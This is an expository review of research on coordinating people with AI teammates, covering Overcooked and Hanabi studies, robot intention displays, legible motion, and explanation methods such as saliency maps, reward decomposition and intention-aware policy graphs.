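# Communicating the Intentions of an Opaque AI Teammate That Has No Plan to Show

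## Why people struggle to coordinate with an agent that outputs one action at a time

Human-AI coordination research studies how a person and an AI agent can work together on a task that they win or lose as a team. Many of the agents in this research learn by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network acts in a simulated world and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to collect more reward over time. Such agents can become very good at games and at controlling robots, but they often make awkward partners for people, partly because the person cannot tell what they will do next.

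In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a human and a robot who have to swap places in a narrow space, passing either above or below an obstacle between them. They both get through if they take different routes, but meet in the middle if they take the same one. So the human has to guess the robot's route, while the robot's best route depends on the human's. Two people would settle this with a word or a nod, and a robot that had already computed its path could draw it on a screen. But a robot whose network outputs only one move at a time, such as "left", has not computed a path that it could draw.

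### A policy without a readable plan

Researchers write such a task down as a two-player Markov decision process. It has a set of states *S*, where a state records everything that matters at one moment, such as where both players stand and what they carry. Each player has a finite set of actions. On every time step both players act at once, and a transition function *T* takes the current state and the pair of actions to the next state:

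*s*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ¹, *a*ₜ²)

A reward function *R* then gives both players the same numerical reward for the step. The team aims to maximize the expected sum of these rewards over the whole game.

An atomic action is the smallest move a player can make in one time step, such as "move left". A policy, written π, maps what an agent observes to a probability for each atomic action it could take next. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang et al., 2025) writes the expected return of a game as *V*(π₁, π₂), with one policy for each player. A policy therefore has an expected return only when it is paired with a particular partner's policy.

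A function of this sort can act purposefully without a plan. A walker can reach a distant village by obeying the signpost at every crossroads. The walk looks planned, but no list of turns exists anywhere, because each post gives only one direction. Training produces something like the signposts. It makes a move more probable in the kinds of state where that move tended to bring reward, even when the reward arrived many steps later. The resulting policy will steer around an obstacle towards its goal, with the network computing each action anew from the current state.

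It is safer to say that these agents have no readable plan than that they have no plan. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) reserves the term "explicit planning" for agents that try out actions in a simulator or learned model before they act, and those agents have a plan to show. Other agents run no such search but still behave somewhat as if they planned. For instance, they play better when given more computation before each move. If they have plans, those plans are in hidden activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network, which a teammate cannot read directly.

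Giving the human the policy itself would help less than one might expect. Anyone can compute the agent's next action from the policy and the current state, but the action after that depends on a state that does not exist yet. For this reason, Chung and colleagues point out, even full access to the policy does not directly yield the distribution of future actions. Their agents act alone, and a partner makes prediction harder because the next state also depends on what the human does. If the human has six possible actions per step, the agent's second action may depend on which of the 6 they take, its third on which of 36 pairs, and its fifth on which of 1,296 sequences. Most of those sequences probably make no difference to the agent, so the count overstates the real uncertainty, but some do change what it does. In one game that Wang and colleagues examined, the agent's shortest way to its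 destination led down, but it went left because the human was standing there. The human also chooses where to stand partly by guessing where the agent will go.

### What the agent will do, why, and whether it will stick to it

A teammate may want to know what the agent will do, why it will do it, or whether it is committed to doing it. Answering one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. A human who is told "The robot will take the upper route" knows what the robot will do now, but not whether it prefers that route or is only avoiding someone who happens to be standing near the lower one.

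*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a precise test for why an agent acted. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome by its action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that other action been guaranteed to cause the outcome too. Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still set the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so its destruction is a side effect. The same test would distinguish between two reasons an agent might step away from a cooking pot, even though the step looks the same from the outside. If the agent would have stayed put had it already been holding a clean dish, it was going for a dish. If it would have stayed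 put had its partner already had a free path, it was making room.

Ward and colleagues distinguish this notion from intentions for the future, and commitment is of the second kind. Commitment concerns what an agent would do if circumstances changed, such as whether the robot would keep to the upper route if the human stepped into it. A policy that computes each move afresh stores no commitment, though it may keep to its course as persistently as if it did. Wang and colleagues use an AI partner's "intention" to mean roughly what the agent is on course to do, without any commitment to do it. A forecast of intention in this sense can be right about the next few moves and still be a poor basis for an agreement.

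### Overcooked and the agents that play it

Much of the research on these problems uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced as a test of coordination. Two cooks share a small grid kitchen. They carry onions to a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it, and each soup earns the team 20 points. In the version that Wang and colleagues used, a pot starts cooking by itself once it holds three onions and takes 20 time steps. Each cook has six actions: move up, down, left or right, interact with whatever is in front of them, or wait. A cook cannot enter a cell that the other occupies, and if both head for the same free cell, neither moves, so the narrow passage problem comes up often in a cramped kitchen. Wang and colleagues ran the game at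 five steps per second, which gives a person a fifth of a second to interpret each move.

People and agents have to coordinate on two levels (Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2025, *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions*). They must keep out of each other's way, and they must divide the work so that they do not both fetch a dish for a single soup. In the paper's example, a cook can carry every onion around the kitchen to the pot, which works tolerably with any partner. The cook can also leave onions on the middle counter for the partner to pick up from the other side, which is faster but fails completely if the partner does not understand the plan. The partner can infer very little about which strategy the cook is using from one atomic action.

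How well people coordinate with an agent depends a good deal on how it was trained. A self-play (SP) agent trains only with copies of itself, and the copies can settle into habits that no outsider would guess. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues give the example of an agent that holds on to its onion until its teammate stands on a certain spot and faces a certain way. Carroll and colleagues found in 2019 that SP agents scored very well when paired with themselves, but when paired with a model of human play, they scored significantly worse than agents trained to play with that model. The pattern was the same but weaker with real people.

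Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) proposed Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They trained a population of self-play agents, saved earlier snapshots of each to serve as less skilled partners, and then trained a new agent to play well with both the snapshots and the finished agents. FCP agents scored significantly higher with unfamiliar people than self-play agents did, and people preferred them.

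These agents are old, but work on better ones has not fully solved the problem. *OvercookedV2* (2025) describes trained agents that stall even in the simplest kitchen when a human does something unusual, such as putting plates on several counters. They stand in a corner or repeatedly pick up and put down the same onion. Chaudhary and colleagues trained their agent against simulated partners chosen to expose its weaknesses, and tested it with 40 people. It beat the previous best method by 38% in the harder of two kitchens and did not differ significantly from it in the other. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies both the kitchens and the partners during training, and includes a test with 73 people. In its simulated games in 100 unseen kitchens, agents trained on one layout, including FCP, failed to perform.

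This work is a useful but separate remedy. It helps the agent cope with whatever the human does, but gives the human no information about what the agent will do. For example, two adaptable partners who meet in a corridor can still step to the same side, and then both move to the other.

### What the human is missing, and what a forecast is worth

Human-factors researchers, following Mica Endsley, call a person's understanding of an ongoing situation "situation awareness" and divide it into three levels. Level 1 is the current state, for example that the agent is holding an onion two cells from the pot. Level 2 is what that state means, such as that the pot already has two onions in it, so this one will start the soup. Level 3 is what will happen next, such as that the agent will go up and around to the pot, through the cell the human was about to enter. Overcooked shows the whole kitchen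 on the screen, so a player can get level 1 just by watching, and anyone who knows the rules can mostly work out level 2, but an opaque partner makes level 3 harder.

It seems natural to fill the gap with a forecast, for instance from a separate model that has learned from records of the agent's play. How much would that be worth? Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that the human gets through the narrow passage whenever they correctly anticipate the robot's route. Unaided, they guess it with probability *g*. A display shows a forecast that is right with probability *q*. Someone who always follows the display succeeds with probability *q* where they would have succeeded with probability *g*, so following it gains

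*q* − *g*

Suppose a forecast is right 80% of the time. If the human can only guess at random between the two routes, then *g* = 0.5 and following the forecast gains 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, or 30 more clean passes per hundred. If the human knows this robot well, or the corridor makes one route obvious, so that *g* = 0.95, then following the same forecast gives 0.8 − 0.95 = −0.15, or 15 fewer clean passes per hundred.

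The calculation leaves out a lot. People follow some forecasts and ignore others, and a person who could spot the bad ones would do better than *q* or *g* alone. Reading a display also takes attention away from the game. Still, the calculation suggests that a forecast's usefulness depends not only on its accuracy but also on how well people were guessing without it, which will vary with the kitchen, the agent and the amount of practice.

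### A capable partner that people did not like

An opaque partner hurts more than the team's score. Some early evidence comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own and can exchange only a limited number of hints. The best possible score is 25. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña et al., 2021), 29 people played three games with each of two AI partners, without being told which was which. SmartBot follows rules written by a programmer. Other-Play was trained by reinforcement learning, using a method meant to help it work with partners it hadn't trained with.

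Scores with SmartBot and Other-Play did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but when asked to compare the partners directly, people preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, found it more reliable, and said that they understood it better and that it understood them better. They rated the two evenly only on mental workload, and some players explained that Other-Play took little effort because they had given up on it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". The highest score anyone reached with Other-Play was 24 points, and all three people who reached it gave the most extreme rating available in favour of SmartBot.

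The 19 players who rated themselves as experienced judged Other-Play more harshly than the 10 novices did, while the two groups felt much the same about SmartBot. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which they can't do with an unpredictable partner. That seems plausible, though the study did not test it. Other-Play agents can also develop private conventions, such as using a colour hint to mean "discard your fifth card", which a human is unlikely to work out within three games.

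The experiment had only 29 participants, most of them keen players, so its findings warrant caution. The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the scores were equal, and the comparison involved only one agent of each type. Participants received no extra information about what Other-Play was about to do, so the experiment cannot show that such information would have improved their opinion of it.

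In a larger follow-up, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) returned to Hanabi with 241 people to find which measurable properties of an agent make people like it as a partner. They first measured the AI agents in ways that need no human player, using task performance, information theory and game theory, then checked how well each measure matched people's preferences. Team score only weakly predicted how much people liked a partner.

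## Showing the plan when the agent has one

Many robots work out their movements before they make them. An arm fetching a screwdriver from a crowded table usually runs a motion planner, a program that searches for a collision-free path to the target. The planner produces a list of joint angles, one set for each moment of the movement. A task planner does the same for larger steps, producing a list such as "fetch the screwdriver, hand it over, put it back". Both lists are plans in the full sense, because the robot stores them before it acts and uses them to choose its actions.

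Communicating such a plan takes three steps. The planner computes it, an interface presents it to a person, and the person adjusts, perhaps by moving a hand out of the way. The interface might use a line on the floor, a ghost image of the arm or a spoken sentence. The person doesn't have to guess what the robot will do, but each step can fail separately. The interface may present a correct plan confusingly, and a person who understands the plan may have no useful way to respond.

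### Seeing where a robot arm will go

*Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (Rosen, Whitney and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people can read a robot arm's plan. Its 32 participants judged whether each of 14 arm movements would hit blocks on a table. The blocks hid one another, so no single viewpoint showed all of them. In one condition, participants wore a HoloLens, a headset that overlays 3D graphics on the wearer's view, and saw the planned movement as a series of blue arms above the real table. In another, they saw the same blue arms on a monitor and turned the view with a mouse. In a third, they had no display and watched the real arm move, pressing a button to stop it if they expected a collision.

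People judged 76% of the movements correctly with the headset, 66% with the monitor and 60% with no display. They were significantly more accurate with the headset than with either alternative, but not significantly more accurate with the monitor than with no display (p = 0.065), although the monitor showed the entire path. They also decided faster with the headset, taking 11.95 seconds on average against 19.39 with the monitor. These averages give a 38% reduction. Rosen and colleagues report it as 62%, which is how much longer people took with the monitor than with the headset.

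The condition without a display always came first, so lack of practice may explain some of its low score. The comparison between headset and monitor is more reliable, because half the participants used the monitor first. Even when the headset showed the whole plan over the table, people got about a quarter of the movements wrong.

Those participants only judged the robot's movements. In *Mixed Reality as Communication Medium for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Macciò, Carfì and Mastrogiovanni, 2022), 12 people built a wooden chair with a robot that fetched the parts and tools. Each time the person pressed a joystick, the robot read the next action from a fixed list in a text file. A motion planner then computed the arm's path, and a mixed reality headset played it as a hologram three seconds before the real arm followed. Each person built the chair twice, once with the hologram and once without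 a headset.

With the hologram, participants had significantly fewer accidental collisions (p < 0.01), and at least half had none. They also helped the robot more often, for instance by straightening a badly placed tool before the gripper reached it (p < 0.04). This is hard to do without knowing which tool the arm is going for. But the work took about as long either way (p = 0.381). Macciò and colleagues suggest this is because the scripted actions took the same time in both conditions, and the robot lost only a few seconds to each collision in an assembly of ten minutes or more.

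This was a small pilot study, and wearing a headset may have made people move more carefully. The three-second head start would also be hard to copy in a faster task. In Overcooked at five steps per second, the agent would have to delay each move by 15 steps, which is most of a soup's cooking time.

### Knowing where the robot is, and knowing what it will do

One might expect a drawn path to help most with level 3 of situation awareness, what comes next. Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026), in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC*, tested this with 30 people in a cluttered room made to resemble a search-and-rescue site. A robot dog went ahead to find places that needed attention, and the participant followed and solved a word puzzle at each one. Red arrows showed the robot's path for the next 4.5 metres. Half the participants saw the arrows on the floor through a headset, and the other half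 saw the same information on a phone map.

The researchers paused the task three times, blanked the view and asked questions. At the first pause, 13 of the 15 headset users knew where the robot was relative to them, compared with 7 of the 15 phone users. The headset users were no better at knowing what the robot's movements meant or what it would do next. They also did not notice more of their surroundings, and eye tracking suggests a reason. They looked at their map far less than the phone users did, but they spent the time saved looking at the floating graphics, and both groups spent about 30% of their fixation time on the physical room.

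Both groups could see the robot's path, so this experiment compared two ways of showing a plan and did not test whether showing one is better than showing nothing. The groups had 15 people each, which may have been too few to detect a moderate benefit. Still, it's a little surprising that arrows on the actual floor did not help people say where the robot was heading.

The robot in this study had no planner of its own. A researcher drove it by hand along a route fixed in advance, and the arrows showed that route. Another recent headset study, *Evaluating the Impact of Adaptive Extended Reality on Human-Robot Interaction* (Tornberg, Torck and colleagues, 2026), displays the upcoming position of a robot's gripper, but the person wearing the headset steers the robot, so the display shows the operator's own intention.

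### A planning agent in Overcooked

In *Trusting Artificial Agents*, Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian (2023) paired 60 people recruited online with a planning agent that plays Overcooked, which they adapted from Carroll and colleagues. After a short tutorial, everyone played 50 rounds of 50 seconds. Half also saw the agent's intentions at three levels, roughly its overall goal, its current step towards that goal and the movement it was about to make.

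People who saw the intentions trusted the agent more (p = 0.028) and gave it more credit for the team's results (p = 0.019). They also pressed fewer keys (p = 0.046), which suggests that they left more of the work to it. But the two groups' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.370). As in the Hanabi experiments, people's opinions of their partner were a poor predictor of their score with it.

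In an exploratory analysis, participants who did more themselves tended to score higher, and those who credited the agent with a larger contribution tended to score lower. Le Guillou and colleagues conclude that, in this set-up, acting alone worked better than trying to coordinate with the agent. If so, the display may have encouraged people to rely on the agent more than its ability justified. These correlations can't establish that, but they are a reason not to treat higher trust as a success in itself.

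### Choosing which parts of a plan to show

An arm movement fits into one picture, but a long plan may not. A plan for an uncertain task often has branches, such as welding a part if it fits and sending it back if it doesn't. A plan with ten such two-way branches in a row can unfold in up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, which is too many for a person to watch an animation of each.

*Communicating agent intentions for human-agent decision making under uncertainty* (Porteous, Lindsay and Charles, 2023) addresses this problem in shipbuilding. Its method generates the complete branched plan, then selects a few possible runs that differ as much as possible from one another. An interface demonstrated two years earlier (Porteous, Lindsay and Charles, 2021) displays these runs in 3D. In a study comparing modes of presentation, this approach improved people's understanding of what the agent intended and how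 the plan could turn out. The method is meant for a person deciding when to leave control to the agent and when to take over. That person has much more time to study the plan than someone sharing a kitchen with an agent.

Speech needs even more selection, because a planned trajectory is a long table of numbers. *CoRI*, by Wang, Küçüktabak and colleagues (2025), turns such a table into sentences for someone a robot is washing, shaving or feeding. The table gives the position, speed, grip and intended force of the robot's hand at each moment. The software splits it wherever the gripper opens or closes, a force starts or stops, or the hand pauses for more than two seconds. It draws each piece on a camera image of the scene, with colours for speed and force, and uses GPT-4o, which takes both images and text, to interpret the drawing. A second language model then writes one sentence per piece.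 The robot speaks the first sentence before it moves, and starts each later sentence early enough that the matching movement begins halfway through it.

Sixteen people tried mock versions of the three tasks and rated their understanding of the robot higher with CoRI than with silence or a fixed phrase of the form "I'm moving towards your elbow" (p < 0.01 for both). The fixed phrase is a weak baseline, and the ratings measure only how well people felt they understood the robot. But CoRI's sentences matched the plans well. An automatic check estimated the probability that each sentence followed from a correct description of the movement, and the average was 0.95 in all three tasks.

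The table of numbers records that the hand will move from wrist to elbow with increasing force, but not that the purpose is to wash the arm. The language model infers the purpose from the picture, so even here, where the path is certain, the stated reason for it is partly a guess.

### Exchanging several steps

A human partner may also want to influence the plan. Chen, Zhao and colleagues studied this in a maze game called Gnomes at Night (*Human-Agent Coordination in Games under Incomplete Information via Multi-Step Intent*, 2024). Two players take turns moving one shared piece, and each sees walls that the other cannot. A player can send the other an "intent", which here means a series of positions the sender wants the partner to visit. An intent is therefore a request, but the receiver can often infer from it the route the sender has in mind.

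The agent keeps a running estimate of where the hidden walls are. It chooses its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of moves and concentrates on those that turn out well. When the human has sent an intent, the agent adds a reward bonus for visiting the requested positions. This bonus influences the agent's plan, but the agent can still turn away from a requested square if its estimate puts a wall in the way.

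In a study with 18 students, the success rate was 18.52% higher with this agent than with one that followed simple rules, and 5.56% higher than with an earlier method whose intents covered only a single step. Participants also reported less mental effort and frustration. Chen and colleagues report no significance tests, and with so few people the 5.56% difference could easily be chance. The study provides some evidence that a planning agent that takes requests is a better partner than a rule-based one, but very little that intents covering several steps work better than those covering one.

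### Movement that gives away the goal

A robot can also show its goal through the way it moves, without a display. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties of motion. Motion is predictable if a person who already knows the goal would expect it, which usually means an efficient path. It is legible if a person who does not know the goal can quickly infer it from the start of the movement. When two cups stand close together, a straight reach for the right-hand cup is predictable, but at first it looks much like a reach for the other cup. Swinging out to the right first is less efficient but more legible.

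Their model assumes that the observer expects efficient movement. Suppose the hand started at *S* and is now at *Q*. For each possible goal *G*, the observer considers how much of a detour the movement so far would be if *G* were the goal:

detour(*G*) = *C*(*S*→*Q*) + *V*(*Q*→*G*) − *V*(*S*→*G*)

Here *C* is the cost of the path already taken, and *V* is the cost of the cheapest path between two points. The larger the detour, the less likely the goal:

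*P*(*G* | path so far) ∝ *P*(*G*) · exp(−detour(*G*))

This example uses invented distances, with path length in decimetres as the cost function. Two cups stand 12 decimetres ahead of the hand, one 5 to the left and the other 5 to the right, so each is 13 away in a straight line. The observer initially considers them equally likely. If the hand moves 4 decimetres straight towards the right-hand cup, the detour is zero for that cup and about 1.6 for the left-hand one, and the observer gives the right-hand cup a probability of 83%. If the hand instead moves 4 decimetres directly to the right, the detour is about 3 for the right-hand cup and 6 for the left-hand one, and the probability rises to 95%. But the whole reach to the right-hand cup is then about 16 decimetres instead of 13, an increase of 23%.

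A longer reach is worthwhile if the human uses the early information to avoid conflicting with the agent's work, but it achieves nothing if nobody is watching. Too wide a swing may also mislead the observer into thinking the hand is heading for something else.

The same idea applies to whole sequences of actions. *Human-AI Symbiosis* (Zahedi and Kambhampati, 2021) surveys methods that make an agent's behaviour easier to interpret, including "explicable" planning, in which the agent chooses a plan close to the one the human expects. These methods all depend on a model of what the human expects, and when that model is wrong, the agent may choose a less efficient plan that gives its partner no information.

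### A plan must exist, and the agent must follow it

Showing a plan helps a teammate only if the agent has a plan and follows it long enough for the human to act on what they saw. Most of the robots above followed their plans because the researchers had arranged it. The chair-building robot worked through a fixed script, CoRI described trajectories that planners had finished in advance, and a researcher kept the robot dog on its route.

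An agent can have a plan and still fail to follow it. The robot in the narrow passage might plan to take the upper route and draw it on the floor. If the human steps towards the upper side before looking down, the robot might plan again, find that the lower route is now quicker and redraw its line, just as the human notices the old line and moves towards the lower side to make room. Both lines were accurate when the robot drew them. The robot could avoid this by keeping to any route it has shown, even when a slightly better one turns up, but it would give up some efficiency to be more reliable.

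A reactive policy, such as that of a self-play agent in Overcooked, has no plan for an interface to draw. Wang, Küçüktabak and colleagues acknowledge that CoRI works with preplanned trajectories but not with policies trained by reinforcement learning to output short-range actions. They attribute this partly to the language models' response time. Faster models would reduce the delay, but CoRI would still need a trajectory to describe.

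They suggest obtaining a plan by running the policy ahead in a parallel simulation. This would produce a list of future moves that CoRI could put into words. Search-based agents such as MuZero already produce something similar when they search through possible futures before a move. But a reactive policy would not use the list to choose its actions, so the list would be a forecast, and only as accurate as the simulation's prediction of what the human will do.

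## Explaining a policy that has no plan

Explanations could be useful to a teammate because a person who understood how an agent chooses its moves might be able to work out the next few without seeing a plan. Many are post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training to account for the policy's behaviour. They vary in how much they help predict future moves. For example, "The robot went up because you were standing near the lower route" explains a move that has already happened, and it helps at the next encounter only if the person draws the right lesson from it.

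Several of the methods below explain agents that learn a Q-function. *Q*(*s*, *a*) estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy, with later rewards counting for less. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. A Q-value is a single number, so it does not describe the events that would lead to that reward.

### Saliency maps and reward bars

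A saliency map highlights the parts of an agent's input that most affect its output. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, made such maps for an agent that plays Ms. Pac-Man. Their method erases one object at a time from the screen and recalculates the Q-value:

influence of the object = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s* without the object, *a*)

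Suppose that moving right is worth 50 with a ghost on the screen and 80 without it. The ghost's influence is then −30, so it counts against moving right. An object with a positive influence counts in favour of it.

Reward decomposition instead separates the kinds of reward that the agent expects. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, applied it to a simple strategy game in which the agent repeatedly has to attack one of four areas of a map. The game has six types of reward, such as points for damaging an enemy fort and penalties for damaging a friendly one. The agent learns a separate Q-function for each type *c* and chooses its action by their sum:

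*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *Q*_c(*s*, *a*)

A screen can then show each possible attack as a set of bars, one per type. Two attacks might both be worth 60 points, but one earns 60 safely while the other earns 100 and loses 40 for damaging a friend. This is not strictly a post-hoc method, since the agent has to learn the separate functions during training.

Neither saliency maps nor reward bars list the agent's upcoming moves. In Overcooked, a saliency map could show that a pot influences the agent's choice without showing whether the agent will go there now or fetch another onion first. Reward bars show future reward only as a total, so the gain could be one step away or ten.

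### How well observers predicted the next action

Anderson and colleagues tested both methods on 124 people with no AI training. One group saw saliency maps, another saw reward bars, a third saw both, and a control group saw only the game. At each of 14 decision points, participants predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw what it did and their group's explanation, if any. The experiment therefore tested whether explanations of earlier decisions help people predict a new one.

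At the end, participants described how the agent worked. Those who had seen both reward bars and saliency maps gave significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = 0.005). People who had seen reward bars, with or without saliency maps, did better than those who had not (p = 0.012). The evidence that saliency maps helped was weaker (p = 0.086).

Eight people, all of whom had seen reward bars, spotted a flaw in the agent. It predicted heavy penalties for damaging its own side, although it never attacked a friend if it had another option. It had learned its values while it was still making random moves, some of which hit friends, and the penalties stayed in its estimates after the random moves stopped. The bars accurately showed these outdated estimates.

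Better descriptions did not consistently lead to better predictions. At four of the decision points, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly, so explanations had little room to improve accuracy. At others, the agent did something counter-intuitive, such as attacking an enemy elsewhere when it could have saved a friend. Every group scored 25% or less at these points, no better than picking one of the four areas at random. At three more, people who had seen both explanations predicted worst and the control group predicted best. Accuracy did not appear to improve over the session.

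Some participants with both explanations tried to take everything into account, and one complained that it was "confusing all around". This group had eight minutes for most decisions but still ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. In the longer journal version, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Anderson and colleagues call the combination "far from a panacea".

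*Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams* (Karten, Tucker and colleagues, 2022) later gave a simpler and more negative account of these results. It states that observers given such explanations could not predict the next action better than chance, citing both the strategy game and Ms. Pac-Man. For the strategy game, this is true of some decisions but clearly false of others.

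It doesn't fit the Ms. Pac-Man results either. Iyer and colleagues showed 40 people short clips that stopped just before an important move. Half then saw ordinary screenshots of the last moments, half saw saliency maps of them, and everyone predicted which way Ms. Pac-Man would go. The saliency group got 58.0% right and the screenshot group 56.5%, a difference that was not significant. Iyer and colleagues did not compare either score with chance, but walls blocked some directions, so guessing would have scored between 25% and 50%. If the spreads given in the paper are standard deviations, both averages would be about 2.8 standard errors above chance even at 50%, so the people with saliency maps could predict the agent's moves.

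This comparison also put the maps at a slight disadvantage, because they replaced the screenshots and showed neither walls nor what each object was. In one clip, 75% of the screenshot group expected Ms. Pac-Man to turn left for a cherry, while 60% of the saliency group correctly expected her to keep going down towards some pellets. The map showed that the agent gave cherries less weight than people do. In another clip, though, the screenshot group did better.

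Saliency maps may be better for finding out whether an agent relies on the wrong thing. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) reports a survey of 31 students who watched two agents play Breakout, a game of bouncing a ball against bricks. One agent had learned to rely on hint pixels that researchers had added to the screen. After watching the plain video, 67.7% of the students thought this agent was attending to the ball. When they watched again with saliency maps, 67.7% identified the hint pixels. Such information is useful when choosing a teammate, but it does not help a cook predict which way the other cook is about to turn.

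### Recording the expected future during training

*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) presents a method meant to recover the future states that the agent's training led it to expect after an action, which a Q-value leaves out. The method keeps a second table alongside the Q-values, called a belief map, **H**. For each state and action, **H**(*s*, *a*) lists how often the agent can expect to visit every other combination of state and action afterwards, with later visits counting for less.

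Ordinary Q-learning adjusts its estimate after each step, using the reward *r* and the next state *s*′:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, *a*\*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here α is the learning rate, γ is the factor that makes later rewards count for less, and *a*\* is the action with the highest Q-value in *s*′. The belief map gets the same update, with a visit in place of the reward:

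**H**(*s*, *a*) ← **H**(*s*, *a*) + α [**1**(*s*, *a*) + γ **H**(*s*′, *a*\*) − **H**(*s*, *a*)]

The term **1**(*s*, *a*) is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. Because the two updates match, multiplying each expected visit by the reward for that visit and adding up the results gives back exactly the Q-value:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ **H**(*s*, *a*)[*x*, *u*] · *R*(*x*, *u*), summed over all states *x* and actions *u*

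Yau and colleagues prove this by induction. If both tables start at zero, the equation holds at the start, and each update preserves it.

Suppose the robot in the narrow passage chooses the upper route, then moves forward twice, and the second forward move earns 10 points. With γ = 0.9, the finished belief map for "up" contains 1 for the choice itself, 0.9 for the first forward move and 0.81 for the second. Only the second forward move earns a reward, so the Q-value is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. If the lower route is just as long, "down" also has a Q-value of 8.1, but its belief map lists different cells.

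Yau and colleagues use this kind of tie to argue that no general method can recover intended outcomes from an agent after ordinary Q-learning. In their example, a small maze of choices has two equally good routes, each worth 2 points. Someone who sees only that the starting position is worth 2 cannot tell which route the agent expects to take. They conclude that the information has to be collected while the agent learns.

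The argument is sound for explanations that start from the value alone, but behaviour can still be predictable after training. If the robot took the upper route in 95 of its last 100 games, an observer with the records can make a good forecast for the next one. The observer would still need the belief map to see which futures went into the robot's estimate of what an action is worth.

This difference matters for a teammate. In one of the paper's examples, an agent learned blackjack from a small, fixed set of recorded experience. Its belief map showed that it expected to go over 21 more often than it really would. This explains why the agent stopped taking cards too early, but it also makes the map an inaccurate forecast of the game. The belief map of an agent trained by self-play would probably be inaccurate for games with people, because it would describe games with a copy of the agent.

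The map also leaves the order of events unclear. An entry of 0.81 may mean that the agent is certain to make a move two steps from now, or that it has a 90% chance of making it on the next step. The exact guarantee holds only for tables. When neural networks with random starting values replace the tables, the map and the agent's value estimates no longer match at the start, so the proof fails, although Yau and colleagues found that the maps were still informative in practice. They tested the method on blackjack, balancing a pole and driving a taxi, none of which involves a partner.

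### Reading intentions off recorded behaviour

Someone who buys or downloads an agent has no control over its training and may not have access to its network. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) works only from records of what the agent did. It describes each moment of an Overcooked game with a few readable facts, such as what the agent is holding, whether the soup is ready, and which action would bring the agent closer to each object. Each combination of facts becomes a node in a graph. Counting what happened in 1,500 recorded games gives, for each node, the probability of each action the agent might take and of each node that might follow.

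So far the graph contains no goals. A person adds these as guesses, which the paper calls desires. A desire consists of a set of states *S*_d and an action *a*_d that would fulfil it there. For delivering soup, the set contains every state in which the agent holds soup and faces the serving window, and the action is "interact". The intention to fulfil the desire from state *s* is the probability that the agent will eventually do so:

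*I*_d(*s*) = Σ *P*(path) · *P*(*a*_d | last state of the path)

The sum covers all paths from *s* to a state in *S*_d that do not fulfil the desire on the way. Suppose an agent with soup moves towards the window with probability 0.7, after which it delivers with probability 0.9, and wanders off with probability 0.3, after which it delivers with probability 0.2. Its intention to deliver is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

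The person also sets a "commitment threshold", the probability they require before attributing an intention to the agent. In the graph, this agent counts as having an intention at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. The name is unfortunate because the threshold does not test whether the agent would stick to its course if something changed.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use two measures to judge the result. Interpretability is the share of time in which the graph attributes at least one intention to the agent, and reliability is the probability that the agent fulfils an attributed intention. Lowering the threshold raises interpretability and usually lowers reliability. In a kitchen where the two cooks stand in separate halves, one agent had an interpretability of 77% and a reliability of 91% with the threshold at 0.5. In the simplest kitchen, agents that specialised in delivering soup had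 an attributed intention only about 15% of the time. For most of the remaining time they seemed idle, or perhaps were doing something for which nobody had defined a desire.

These reliability figures are calculated from the graph's own probabilities, so they depend on the graph being a good model of the agent. A separate test casts some doubt on that. The researchers had the graph play the game in place of the agent, choosing actions with the recorded probabilities. In the kitchen with separate halves, the average score for one agent's graph apparently fell from 108 points to zero when the nodes left out the partner's position. When the nodes included it, the graph scored about the same as the agent. Yet the intention measures hardly differed between the two versions, so a graph can look reliable by these measures and still miss something the agent's play depends on.

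An agent that acted at random rarely had an attributed intention, but when it did, the reliability was high, because random actions in a cramped kitchen sometimes deliver the soup. Few people would call this an intention to deliver, but the measure captures only what the agent is on course to do.

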